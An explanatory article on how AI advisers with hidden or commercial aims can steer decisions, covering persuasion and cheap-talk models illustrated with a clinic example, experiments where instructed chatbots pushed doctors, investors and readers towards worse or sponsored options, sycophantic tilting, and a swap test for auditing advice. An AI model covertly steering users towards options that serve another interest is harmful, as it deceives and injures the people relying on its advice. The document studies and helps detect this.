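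An instruction to steer in these ways can be very short. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), researchers told a chatbot to discuss all the options in a balanced way and appear neutral while subtly nudging the user towards one of them.

### Which question comes first

An assistant that asks questions before making a recommendation can influence the outcome through the questions alone. Banchio and colleagues treat each question as dividing the remaining options into groups. The user can judge how good each group is on average, but not the individual options inside it, and picks the better group. This repeats until only one option remains.

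Suppose four treatments would be worth the following to a patient, and the system favours A.

| Treatment | Form | Value to the patient |
|---|---|---|
| A | Tablet | 6 |
| B | Tablet | 9 |
| C | Injection | 4 |
| D | Injection | 1 |

If the system first asks whether the patient would prefer tablets or injections, the doctor chooses tablets, which average 7.5 against 2.5 for injections, and then chooses B over A. If the system first asks "Shall we go with A, or look at something else?", the doctor chooses A because the other three options average 4.67, and the conversation ends before B comes up individually.

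This kind of steering can't leave the user with a choice worse than the average of all the options, because at every step the user picks a group that is at least as good on average as the set it came from. That average is 5 here, so no sequence of questions could lead the doctor to C or D. Banchio and colleagues also show that, judging by the averages, the user never has reason to regret an earlier answer, so the doctor would have no sense that anything had gone wrong.

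A real assistant seldom knows the user's values in advance, so it can't be sure which question will work. Banchio and colleagues found that the strategy with the best worst-case guarantee is a series of single suggestions ("this one, or something else?") in a partly random order that favours the options the assistant gains most from. With n options, this secures at least 1/(n − 1) of what the assistant could get if it knew the user's values, or a third with four treatments. Any fixed order can do far worse. Writing for Bocconi University, Banchio concludes that a fully predictable algorithm is fragile. In a clinic, a system that suggests A first on Monday and another profitable treatment first on Tuesday could therefore look merely noisy even if the variation helps it steer decisions.

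The model fits users who are new to the subject better than users who already have an option in mind. A doctor who already knew about B would answer "something else" to get to it, whatever the group's average. The assistant's separate objective doesn't have to be selfish, and Banchio and colleagues mention safety and fairness as possible examples.

### A truthful test that sells treatment A

Most of these methods work best on someone who isn't paying attention. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) showed that an adviser can also gain when the decision-maker is perfectly rational and understands the adviser's motives. In its example, a prosecutor has to report the full outcome of an investigation to a judge but chooses what to investigate.

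In the clinic's version, treatment A helps 30% of patients. Giving A to a patient scores +1 if it helps and −1 if it doesn't, and not giving it scores 0. The clinic therefore gives A only when it believes the chance of success is at least 50%, so without advice it never gives A. The adviser gains whenever the clinic gives A. It can choose which test to run on the patients, and it reports every result truthfully.

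From the adviser's point of view, the ideal test comes out positive for every patient whom A would help and for 3/7 of the others. Out of 100 patients, 30 would benefit, and all 30 test positive. So do 30 of the remaining 70. After a positive result, the clinic's belief that A will help is

(0.3 × 1) / (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 3/7) = 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5

The adviser recommends A to 60 out of 100 patients. The clinic knows that A helps only 30 of them, but that is just enough for it to follow the recommendation every time.

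| Advice | Patients given A | Helped by A | Not helped by A | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Honest | 30 | 30 | 0 | 0.3 |
| The adviser's chosen test | 60 | 30 | 30 | 0 |

The clinic does no better than it would without advice, because the harm to 30 patients cancels the benefit to the other 30. An honest adviser would have given the clinic 0.3.

The adviser can go no higher than 3/7, because with more false positives the clinic's belief after a positive result would fall below 50%, and it would stop using A. In general, the largest share of patients for whom the adviser can get the clinic to use A is the starting probability divided by the clinic's threshold, here 0.3/0.5. If A helped 60% of patients, the clinic would use it for everyone by default, and the adviser would do best to provide no information.

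All of the mistakes are false positives, so a negative result is completely reliable. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove more generally that when the decision-maker takes the action the adviser likes least, that action is certainly the right one. A clinic that reviewed only the patients who were refused A would therefore find no mistakes.

The clinic is still no worse off than before. *Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver* (2026) explains that a rational decision-maker can't lose from this kind of persuasion, because they can always ignore the message. It proves the same for people who move their beliefs only part of the way the evidence warrants.

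But the theory applies only to decision-makers who understand how their information is produced, according to Kamenica's (2019) review of later research. If the clinic wrongly believes that the adviser is honest, the adviser can recommend A to all 100 patients. The clinic then helps 30 and fails 70, for an average score of −0.4, so it would have done better with no adviser.

The example is also much simpler than real advice, because each patient can be in only two states. In the forum post *Bayesian persuasion*, the economist Tadepalli applies the model to persuasive AI and expects that listing every possible state of the world would usually be impossible in practice. That makes the exact optimum hard to calculate, but a developer might get near it without calculating it. Clinics might cancel their subscriptions when A fails too often. If so, a developer who kept the versions of a model that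 sold the most A over several years would tend to end up with versions that recommend A about as often as clinics will tolerate.

### Whether a trained model keeps to a known policy

The 60% result depends on what economists call the *commitment assumption*. *Information Bargaining* (2025) breaks it into three steps: the adviser chooses a policy before seeing the case, tells the decision-maker what the policy is, and then follows it. But when a patient tests negative, the adviser would gain by breaking the policy and reporting a positive result. If the clinic expects that, it has no reason to trust positive results.

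Kamenica and Gentzkow argue that the assumption is roughly true in some settings. Medical journals require researchers to register the design of a trial before they enrol anyone, and a rating agency can commit to a formula before it scores hospitals.

A trained model seems to satisfy much of the assumption automatically. Its weights stay the same from one patient to the next, and its policy already covers what it does with a negative result, so it has no separate moment to break a promise. Because the software picks words at random, the model can even follow a policy of recommending A to 3/7 of the patients who shouldn't have it.

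The clinic, however, doesn't know what that policy is. *Certified Learning and Equilibrium Implementation under Opaque Partial Commitment* (2026) distinguishes a policy that the decision-maker cannot see from one that nobody enforces. A frozen model mainly has the first problem. The clinic could reduce it by following up patients. If A helps only half of those who get it on the system's recommendation, the clinic learns how far to rely on a recommendation of A. It would need a fair number of cases, and the developer would have to keep the model and its instructions unchanged in the meantime.

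Enforcement becomes a problem when someone can change the advice from outside. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* studies reports that follow an official rule only some of the time and otherwise contain whatever an interested party wants. Suppose the clinic's model recommends A to exactly the patients who need it, but a sales team can override it for a random share of patients and recommend A regardless. If the team overrides half of the cases, A is recommended to all 30 patients who need it and to 35 who don't, so a recommendation of A is right only 46% of the time. The clinic should then ignore the recommendations, even though the model itself works correctly. The break-even point is again 3/7, here the share of cases the team overrides.

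An adviser who can't commit can still steer a clinic's decision. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that commitment gives an adviser at least as much as any other way of communicating with a decision-maker who interprets the messages correctly, so 60% is a ceiling. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025) shows that, under general conditions, an adviser can do as well as one with full commitment by running tests in private and then choosing which results to disclose. The adviser can't fake a result, but the decision-maker doesn't know how many tests there were. A developer that commissions many private studies of A and publishes some of them is in a similar position.

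### Why knowing the adviser's lean is not enough

A clinic that knows its adviser leans towards A may still be unable to correct for the lean and recover the truth. Crawford and Sobel (1982) explained why in *Strategic Information Transmission*. They studied what economists now call *cheap talk*, in which the adviser can say anything without penalty and has made no commitment about what it will say. They found that an adviser whose preferences differ from the listener's will reveal only a range that contains the truth.

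Suppose the clinic has decided on A and has to choose a dose between 0 and 1, where 1 is the maximum. The patient's ideal dose is equally likely to be anywhere on this scale. The ideal dose is available to the system but not to the clinic. The clinic's loss is the square of the distance between the dose it gives and the ideal. The developer earns money on every milligram, and the system's objective is best met by a dose 0.1 above the ideal. The clinic knows the size of this bias.

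The system could report the ideal dose plus 0.1, and the clinic could subtract 0.1. But the system would then have to add 0.2 to get the dose that its objective favours. The clinic would respond by subtracting 0.2, and the system by adding 0.3. The reports would keep rising until they bunched at the top of the scale, where they would no longer distinguish one patient from another.

A vaguer report can remain truthful. Suppose the system reports only whether the ideal dose is below or above 0.3, and the clinic responds with the middle of that range, 0.15 or 0.65. For a patient whose ideal dose is exactly 0.3, the system favours 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both doses. It gains nothing by misreporting this patient, or anyone else. A split at 0.5 would not work, because the two doses would be 0.25 and 0.75. For a patient whose ideal dose is 0.45, the system would favour 0.55, which is closer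 to 0.75, so it would report that the ideal dose is above 0.5. A game theory lecture on MIT OpenCourseWare derives the general rule that the split comes at ½ minus twice the gap in preferences.

Three messages would be more informative, but they aren't possible here. Dean (2017), in *Cheap Talk*, works out how many messages a given gap allows. If b is the gap and N is the number of messages, the shortest range has length

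1/N − 2b(N − 1)

This has to be above zero. With a gap of 0.1, it is 0.3 for two messages and about −0.07 for three. With a gap of 0.25 or more, it is not above zero even for two messages, so the clinic learns nothing.

With two messages, the clinic's average loss is 0.031. It would be 0.083 if the clinic gave everyone a dose of 0.5 without advice, and zero with an honest adviser. The system would also do better by its own standard if the clinic could rely on it to report the exact ideal dose, because its average loss would fall from 0.041 to 0.01.

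Subtracting works on a frozen model, unlike on a strategic adviser, if the model's training ended before the clinic started subtracting and the model simply adds 0.1 to every dose. It worked for the same reason on the adviser that always overestimated A by 6 points. But if the developer retrains the model to increase sales at clinics that have learned to subtract, the training would favour versions that add more.

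### Advice that tilts towards what people want to believe

In these examples, the adviser stood to gain from a sale. Egorov and Sonin (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice*, analyse an AI that weighs both accuracy and how well off its user feels. The AI has better information than the user about a relevant fact, such as how a new tax will affect employment. Since people often prefer one answer, the AI has an incentive to tilt its advice towards it.

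Sophisticated users expect the bias and correct for the predictable part of it. They still learn less than they would from an honest adviser, because the AI also makes its messages less responsive to the facts. If a supporter of the tax is told "it will probably help" whether the evidence is strong or mediocre, they can discount the optimism but still can't tell how strong the evidence is.

Naive users underestimate the tilt, so they mistake accommodation for information. A simple model in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) shows what this can do to a disagreement. Two users start with different estimates, and the AI tilts its advice by the same amount towards each user's side:

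change in the gap between them = w × [2 × (actual tilt − expected tilt) − initial gap]

The weight that the users give to the advice is w. Suppose w is ½, the actual tilt is 1.5, and one user estimates the effect of the tax at +1 while the other estimates it at −1. If both users expect that tilt, the advice narrows the gap between their estimates from 2 to 1. If neither expects any tilt, the advice widens the gap to 2.5, even though the AI has the same evidence in both cases. The tilt in this model is a fixed amount, so users who expect it can remove it completely. Egorov and Sonin's AI also changes how much its messages depend on the evidence, which is why their sophisticated users lose out too.

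In Egorov and Sonin's model, users who start out better informed get more informative and less tilted advice, so the people who most need advice get the worst advice. Becoming more sophisticated helps people interpret what they read, but it can also make the AI's messages less informative, much as the clinic's subtraction pushed the reported doses up.

Egorov and Sonin find that the distortion matters most when a person's beliefs and wishes diverge, as they would for someone who supports the tax but suspects that it will cost jobs. It matters less in an echo chamber, where people already believe what they want to be true. These predictions rest on assumptions about the AI's incentives and don't establish that any particular chatbot behaves this way. If they carry over to the clinic, the doctor most at risk is the one who doubts that A works but badly wants it to, perhaps because the patient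 is afraid of B.

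## What people do when the advice is misaligned

Experiments can measure how people react to advice, which theories of persuasion have to assume. Researchers typically tell a chatbot to promote one option, hide this instruction from the participants, and see what they choose. In some experiments, the researchers pick the promoted option at random, so the adviser's interest varies between participants while the facts stay the same, as in a swap test. A reliable difference in choices must then come from the interest.

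### Two funds, one of them always worse

In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) gave participants a choice with a right answer. Participants first decided how much experimental money, from 15 to 100 units, to pay into a savings plan in each of six periods. They then chose between two funds that tracked the same index but charged different fees. Fund 1 took 2 units from each payment and 9% of the final value, while Fund 2 took 6 units and 3%.

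final value = (payment − fee per payment) × (1 − percentage fee) × index growth

Index growth is the same for both funds, so it doesn't affect which one is better. For payments of 40 units, the rest of the formula gives 38 × 0.91 = 34.6 for Fund 1 and 34 × 0.97 = 33.0 for Fund 2, so Fund 1 is better. For payments of 100 units, it gives 89.2 and 91.2, so Fund 2 is better. The worse fund is a *dominated option*, meaning it is worse than an available alternative in every possible outcome. No attitude to risk could justify choosing it, but identifying it takes some arithmetic.

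Without advice, 63.7% of investors chose the better fund. Other investors first exchanged messages with a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, which had the fees and the size of the investor's payments. When the researchers asked this model directly which fund was better, it was right 99% of the time. It could therefore normally identify the better fund even when instructed to promote the worse one.

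| Adviser | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted it | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted the worse one |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, presented neutrally | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Chatbot, presented as the bank's | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Paid human adviser | 80.1% | 48.8% |

Compared with no advice, the neutral chatbot raised correct choices by 23.6 percentage points when it promoted the better fund and lowered them by 29.3 points when it promoted the worse one. The human advisers were other participants, who earned £2.50 if the investor chose the fund they had to promote. They moved choices less than the bank's chatbot did, by 9.9 points for the better fund and 13.6 points for the worse one. This gap shrank but remained in a smaller test with people who said they worked as financial advisers.

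It is less clear why the chatbot was more persuasive. Chatbots and people used similar arguments and sent about the same number of messages. When the researchers had GPT-5 mini rate the conversations, it scored the chatbot's advice as more persuasive, but this is weak evidence because the same model had written that advice.

The researchers tested the different kinds of adviser on different days, but adjusting for differences between the groups hardly changed the results. The small stakes are a more serious limitation. Participants earned real money from their investments, but at the index's expected growth, choosing the wrong fund cost them at most about 9 pence, so they had little reason to check the arithmetic. Someone choosing a pension might be more careful.

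### A hidden aim with and without manipulative tactics

Sabour, Liu and colleagues used less clear-cut decisions to test advisers that favoured worse options. Their study appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in September 2026, and an earlier version, *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, describes the method. Each of the 233 participants considered three hypothetical situations. Some chose products, such as a fitness tracker or a weight-loss medication. Others dealt with personal problems, such as a fight with a close friend.

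In the study described in Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026), each situation had four options, one of which the researchers had designed to be best. For the purchases, the worse options were a product that did not exist, one that offered more than the person needed, and one that tied the buyer to a subscription. Participants rated the options, discussed them with an AI adviser for at least ten turns, and rated them again. The advisers had participants' personality profiles.

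A neutral adviser aimed to benefit the user. A misaligned adviser had instructions that gave it 100 points if the user came to prefer a particular worse option, 50 for either of the other worse options, and nothing for the best one. A third adviser had the same aim as the misaligned one, plus a set of established psychological tactics.

| Outcome | Neutral | Hidden aim | Hidden aim and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
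| Switched to a worse option (purchases) | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Switched to a worse option (personal problems) | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Switched to the best option (purchases) | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Switched to the best option (personal problems) | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

These figures come from the main text of the earlier version. Its abstract gives 35.8% and 62.3% for the first two figures in the top row, which would make the gap 27 points rather than 33. The journal article reports that the misaligned advisers multiplied the odds of preferring a worse option by a factor of roughly five to eight, with increases of up to 38 percentage points for purchases and 20 for personal problems.

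The Standard's *HKU-Tsinghua study finds AI assistants can easily manipulate users* (2026) misreported this increase in odds as people choosing poor options "five to eight times more often". If 30% of people would prefer a worse option after neutral advice, the odds are 3 to 7. Multiplying those odds by five gives 15 to 7, or 68% of people. That is a large increase, but only slightly more than double.

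The experiment had no group without advice, so the gap between the neutral and misaligned advisers combines the harm from bad advice with the lost benefit of good advice. In the fund experiment, which separated the two, the harm was slightly larger than the benefit.

The tactics did not reliably add to the effect of the hidden aim. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reported something similar from a much larger Google DeepMind study, with 10,101 participants in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. Participants considered a public policy, an imaginary investment or a choice between two fictitious food supplements. Some talked to a version of Gemini 3 Pro that had a hidden aim and instructions to use manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear or false urgency. Others talked to a version that had the same aim but was told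 not to deceive. A comparison group read cards with arguments for one side.

In the policy conversations, the version instructed to manipulate used manipulative cues in 30.3% of its replies, compared with 8.8% for the other version. Yet the two were about equally effective at changing people's views and getting them to act. For investments, both versions did better than the cards, and the manipulative version did better than the other only at strengthening views people already held. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less persuasion, but such correlations can't show that the appeals made people harder to persuade.

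For supplements, the manipulative version changed more people's minds than the cards did, but the version without instructions to manipulate was worse than the cards at strengthening an existing preference. These results offer limited reassurance about medical advice because the cards were also one-sided, so the experiment measured how much a conversation adds to one-sided reading. Akbulut and colleagues also suggest that the supplement cards may have been unusually persuasive because they looked like reviews from a focus group. Results also differed between countries, most often between India and the other two.

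A clinic that screened its adviser's replies for threats, guilt or false urgency could miss much of the steering, because an adviser with a goal may be able to steer people just by arguing for it.

### Doctors and data analysts

Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues (2026), in *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence*, tested whether expertise protects people from misaligned advice. In the study, 225 physicians from 42 countries made diagnostic and treatment decisions about anonymised cases from neurocritical care, a field in which they all had expertise. Each physician used the same model under two sets of hidden instructions, one to steer them towards correct options and the other to steer them towards harmful ones. A panel of experts had agreed on which options were correct and which were harmful.

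With the harmful instructions, the physicians made the harmful decision 49% of the time, compared with 2% under the helpful instructions. Correct decisions fell from 83% to 25%. More experienced physicians were not clearly better protected.

The study again has no group without AI, so it can't show how many of the correct decisions the physicians would have made alone. The instructions were also more hostile than a typical commercial interest. A system that favours treatment A for a fee will often recommend the right treatment by coincidence, whereas this one was instructed to cause harm. And a doctor with a real patient can examine them, ask a colleague, or wait. Even so, the result is strong evidence that qualified people don't always catch bad advice, even when they have the knowledge to do so.

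Many professional decisions have no single right answer, which leaves more room for an adviser's preference to influence them. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 specialists in causal inference, the statistics of cause and effect, to analyse data with one of Anthropic's AI coding agents. Participants had to estimate what an advisory programme had done for a fictional farming cooperative and recommend whether to expand it. They made four decisions about method, each with two defensible options. A coin flip determined which option the agent would favour, and the agent then made the best honest case for it.

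The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Even when they had already taken a side, they often switched, and an agent that favoured the other option raised the rate of switching by 53 percentage points. The agent also had a randomly chosen lean on the final recommendation, which had a smaller effect of 17 points that could have been due to chance. But the agent's leans together predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one.

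Cornelißen (2026), in *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken*, points out that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. The effect on the four decisions is so large that this probably matters little there. The analysts may not have done anything wrong, since it can be sensible to accept a colleague's suggestion when two options are equally defensible. The risk depends on who or what determines the suggestion. In this study, a coin decided which options the agent favored. If a sponsor had decided instead, the sponsor could have shaped much of the analysis without any false statement or indefensible choice of method for a reviewer to find.

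### Labels, disclosure and warnings

The obvious remedy is to tell people about the adviser's interest. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested this with 2,012 regular e-book readers, who chose a book from a real catalogue and could keep it. The researchers secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page that placed sponsored books near the top. The rest talked to a chatbot based on one of five leading models from late 2025, such as GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.5.

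Depending on its instructions, the chatbot either showed sponsored books first but described them neutrally, or tried to persuade participants to choose one. Some of the people it tried to persuade saw a "Sponsored" label and a warning beforehand that the chatbot would promote certain products. For another group, the chatbot had instructions to hide what it was doing.

| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
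|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot, persuasion | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot, persuasion with labels and a warning | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot, hidden persuasion | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Participants named the books they thought were being promoted. The detection score is the average share of those books that were actually sponsored, with a zero for anyone who noticed no bias. Since a fifth of the books were sponsored, someone choosing at random would pick one 20% of the time. Placement therefore had little effect, while persuasion nearly tripled the rate at which people picked sponsored books. The five models did not differ reliably.

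The label and warning lowered the share of participants choosing a sponsored book by 5.7 points, which was not statistically significant. They may still have helped, since the published standard errors are compatible with a reduction of up to about 12 points, but even that would leave nearly half of participants choosing a sponsored book. Hiding the persuasion lowered the share more, to 40.7%, which is still about twice what chance would give. An adviser that tries not to be noticed therefore seems to lose some of its influence.

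Disclosure also failed in the fund experiment. Greubel and colleagues told investors who used the bank's chatbot that another participant, playing the bank, would earn a bonus that depended on which fund the investor chose. The researchers expected this to make investors more sceptical, but their choices hardly differed from those of investors who used the neutral chatbot. The disclosure did not include the size of the bonus or which fund would earn it, so a more specific one might have worked better.

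Still, investors had enough information to be wary. About the same share chose correctly with the bank's chatbot (62.6%, averaged over the two funds it might promote) as with no advice (63.7%). The recommendation did not help on average, yet investors followed it about 77% of the time. The models of sophisticated users in the previous section assume that people who know about a bias will correct for it, but these investors did not.

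Warnings also failed when the AI helped people write without giving explicit advice. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) reports two experiments by Williams-Ceci and colleagues with 2,582 participants. People wrote a short essay on a debatable subject while a program suggested how to continue their sentences, and its suggestions always favoured one side. In the experiment on standardised testing in schools, participants' opinions ended up nearly half a point closer to the program's side on a five-point scale than those of people who wrote without it. Reading the same arguments as a list had less effect. The shift appeared even among the roughly 30% of participants who accepted none of the suggestions.

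The other experiment used topics such as the death penalty and measured participants' opinions weeks before the writing task. The researchers warned some participants about the bias before they wrote and told others immediately afterwards, but neither reduced the shift in opinion. These experiments measured the shift only shortly after the task, so it may fade. They also used models that are now very old, but the warnings probably failed more because of people than because of the models.

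One possible explanation is that people who are warned know to discount the advice, but not by how much. A doctor who learns that the clinic's system has a financial interest in treatment A still has its arguments for A in mind and no new information about treatment B.

### When advice did not change a decision

AI advice does not always change people's decisions. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, participants entered a real lottery for £97 and said how much they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. Some discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some decided alone. The final sample of 572 people included those who gave the advice.

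On average, people pledged £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice. The differences were not statistically significant, but the study was too small to rule out a moderate effect. The figures are compatible with anything from the AI lowering donations by about £10 to raising them by about £1. Still, the study found nothing like the shifts in the other experiments, which differ from it in several ways.

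| Decision | Did the adviser have an assigned aim? | Stakes | Earlier preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two funds | Yes | A few pence | None, because the exact fees were new |
| Products and personal problems | Yes | Hypothetical | Rated just before the advice |
| E-books | Yes | A book, or $1 instead | Weak |
| Donation | No | A chance of £97 | Strong |

Advice also had large effects in the fund and book experiments, where the stakes were real, so hypothetical stakes can't be the whole explanation. But those real stakes were small. When Salvi and colleagues offered participants $1 in place of the book they had just chosen, more than 60% took the dollar. People who care so little which book they get have little reason to resist a suggestion. Larger stakes might make people more careful, but none of these experiments varied the stakes.

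An earlier preference probably also matters. The amount participants planned to give before the conversation strongly predicted what they finally gave. Most people have some idea of how generous they want to be, whereas nobody in the fund experiment could have had a view about fees they had never seen. But having a view is not enough, since the data analysts often abandoned a side they had already taken. A view may help more when it rests on a person's values than when it rests on a technical judgement the adviser can dispute.

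The adviser's aim seems to be the most important difference. The donation chatbot's instructions were only to give advice and stay on the topic. When the researchers asked the model to make the decision itself, it gave the whole £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. But when it named an amount in conversation, it suggested £36.70 on average, almost the same as the human advisers, so it did not push people to give everything. This complicates the earlier finding that models' preferences between charities predict which one they recommend, because here the advice adapted to the user.

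Advice from an AI with no assigned aim can move people in different directions that cancel out in the average. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* tested ordinary AI advice on 1,500 people across 30 kinds of decision. On average, the advice moved people away from the choice they had been inclined to make, even though the AI tended to flatter them and support their initial view. If a person inclined to donate a lot gives less and a person inclined to donate little gives more, the average donation can stay the same. An adviser with an assigned aim pushes everyone towards the same option, so its effects add up.

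The donation result seems to be weak evidence that people are protected against misaligned advice, since the adviser had no apparent interest to serve. A more direct test would repeat the experiment with one chatbot instructed to raise donations and another instructed to lower them.

### Noticing and satisfaction

People rarely noticed that an adviser was steering them. Of the 190 physicians who made at least one harmful decision with the hostile AI, 141 reported nothing unusual about the AI. Only two physicians suspected systematic steering or manipulation. Of the e-book readers who talked to an unlabeled persuasive chatbot, 22.3% said they had noticed any bias. Those who did were usually right about which books it had promoted, so the difficulty was in becoming suspicious at all.

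Some measures may understate how many people suspect the adviser. Sabour, Liu and colleagues did not ask participants whether the adviser had ulterior motives, but some raised the possibility themselves. For purchases, 13.2% did so with the misaligned adviser and 28.9% with the misaligned adviser that also used tactics. The tactics may therefore have made the steering easier to spot without making it more effective. For personal problems, the figures were only 8.1% and 9.7%, and 2.5% suspected the neutral adviser.

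People may leave an adviser's influence out when they explain their decisions, as many of the data analysts did. The analysts remembered most of their decisions accurately, and more than half considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. A clinic that asked its doctors to write down why they prescribed A might therefore get good medical reasons that came from the adviser.

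Satisfaction ratings are even less help. In the experiment by Sabour, Liu and colleagues, most people called the adviser helpful whatever its aim.

| Called the adviser helpful | Neutral | Hidden aim | Hidden aim and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases | 97.5% | 86.8% | 78.9% |
| Personal problems | 87.1% | 86.4% | 75.6% |

Suppose a clinic thought its adviser was equally likely to be neutral or to have a hidden aim, and then one user called the adviser helpful. The probability of a hidden aim would fall from 50% to 47% based on the figures for purchases, and would barely change based on those for personal problems.

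More ratings would make the average more precise, but the clinic would also need to know what a sound adviser would score in the same setting. The neutral adviser scored 87.1% on personal problems and the misaligned one scored 86.8% on purchases, so an adviser that 87% of a clinic's doctors rated helpful could be either kind.

Ratings fail here because people judge advice using beliefs that the advice may have changed. If an adviser convinces someone that a subscription is the best deal, that person will find the conversation helpful and won't see what they would have chosen otherwise. People also give high ratings for qualities that have little to do with whose interest the advice serves. The e-book readers were more satisfied with every version of the chatbot than with the search page. In the donation study, people rated the AI as much more trustworthy and convincing than human advisers,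 and those who felt that their adviser agreed with them found it less manipulative. People in the experiments on personal conflicts also preferred the sycophantic answers.

Even whether people keep what they chose can be a poor test. Salvi and colleagues found no reliable difference between the conditions in how many participants kept their book instead of taking the dollar. They then told participants which books were sponsored and offered the choice again. In the groups that had faced persuasion, the share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points, and most of those who had chosen to keep their book still did.

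## Testing for a wrong objective from the advice alone

People rarely notice steering and often rate misaligned advisers as helpful, so a clinic that wants to check its own adviser should run controlled comparisons of the advice. This requires the system and a set of patient cases, but no access to the model's internals.

### The swap test

A *swap test* changes only which option serves a suspected interest and checks whether the advice changes. It turns the counterfactual criterion into a procedure. If the clinic suspects that its system favours whichever treatment earns the developer a fee, the test could go like this:

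1. Name the interest precisely. "It favours the treatment with the fee" can be tested, but "it is biased" can't.
2. Write patient cases in which A and B are both reasonable. If B is far better, even a system that leans heavily towards the fee may recommend B, and the test will miss the lean.
3. Make two versions of each case. In one, the system's instructions mention a fee on A, and in the other they mention the same fee on B. Every other word stays the same.
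4. Randomise the order of the versions and which treatment the case lists first. Start a new conversation each time, and ask more than once, because the same record can produce different answers.
5. Take the rate at which the system recommends A when the fee is on A, and subtract the rate when the fee is on B.
6. Repeat all of this with a change that shouldn't matter, such as which treatment comes in a blue box.

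Any extra mention of a treatment might make the system more likely to recommend it, so the last step is a control that replaces the fee with an irrelevant detail, such as a blue box. Suppose the system recommends A in 60% of answers when the fee is attached to A and 42% when it is attached to B, a difference of 18 percentage points. Moving the blue box from A to B makes a difference of 4 points. Roughly 14 of the 18 points then seem to be a response to the fee, and the other 4 to the extra mention.

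The clinic should test the system in the form its doctors use. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026) put 117 real shopping questions to the consumer versions of ChatGPT and Gemini, to Google's AI Overviews, and to the same companies' APIs, which other software uses to access their models. It argues that auditors should study the consumer versions, because shoppers don't normally use APIs. The version tested can change the result. GPT-4o's preference for its own name disappeared when researchers tested it through the API.

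Editing the instructions won't expose an objective learned in training, but a tester can sometimes change the detail that the model learned to respond to. If training rewarded sales for one manufacturer, the tester could invent a drug and change only the maker's name to see whether the advice changes. This wouldn't work for treatment A if the model has learned who makes it.

### The drug-advertisement study

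In November 2026, *The Lancet Digital Health* published a large experiment on the same principle, *Pharmaceutical advertising and drug recommendations by consumer-facing artificial intelligence*, by Mahmud Omar and colleagues. They gave 33 physician-written cases to 12 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic and analysed 258,559 responses. Each case came either alone or straight after a real, clearly labelled drug advertisement (Shryock, 2026, *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads*). The patient's details and the treatment choices stayed the same.

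In the main experiment, the models had to choose one of four drugs. The advertisement described one of them but did not ask the models to recommend it, according to a doctor's summary of the paper (Jeannot, 2026, *ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude : une publicité suffit à orienter leurs recommandations de médicaments*). The models chose that drug in 35% of responses without the advertisement and 47.6% with it.

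The results varied widely around that average. In four combinations of model and case, the advertised drug went from 0% of responses to 100%. Two of these involved dapagliflozin, a drug for heart failure. Jeannot reports increases of more than 20 points for all three Gemini models and between 3 and 18 points for OpenAI's models. The three most advanced Claude models in the study showed no clear effect.

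The advertisements did not clearly increase recommendations of unsupported supplements or plainly inferior drugs. They mostly shifted the choice among drugs that were all clinically appropriate, so a reviewer who compared each answer with the guidelines could have approved nearly all of the answers. The answers also gave little sign of the advertisements' influence. The models' stated confidence did not change, and when models explained their choice freely, only 29.9% of responses mentioned the advertisement, ranging from 5% for GPT-4.1 to 56% for Claude Opus 4.6. Responses that chose the advertised drug repeated 52.7% of the advertisement's claims, compared with 19.4% for the other responses.

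This experiment tests *susceptibility*, meaning how far an interest presented to the model can move its advice. It can't reveal a hidden objective. If training had given one of the models a permanent lean towards dapagliflozin, the model would recommend the drug just as often without the advertisement as with it, and the lean would cancel out of the comparison. The result for the Claude models is good evidence that a labelled advertisement of this kind doesn't move them much, but it doesn't show whether they already have leans.

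The Gemini result doesn't show that those models have an objective of selling drugs, either. They may have treated the advertisement's claims as medical evidence, which would be poor judgement about sources. A tester could check this by presenting the same claims without the advertising label. If the advice changed just as much, the model would be responding to the claims rather than the sponsor. The tester could also swap in an advertisement for a competing drug in the same case.

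The models date from February 2026, and each conversation contained one advertisement and one question. Omar and colleagues did not test specialised medical tools or study whether the advice changed anyone's prescriptions. They placed the advertisement in the model's input, so the study is not evidence that advertisements displayed separately from an answer influence that answer.

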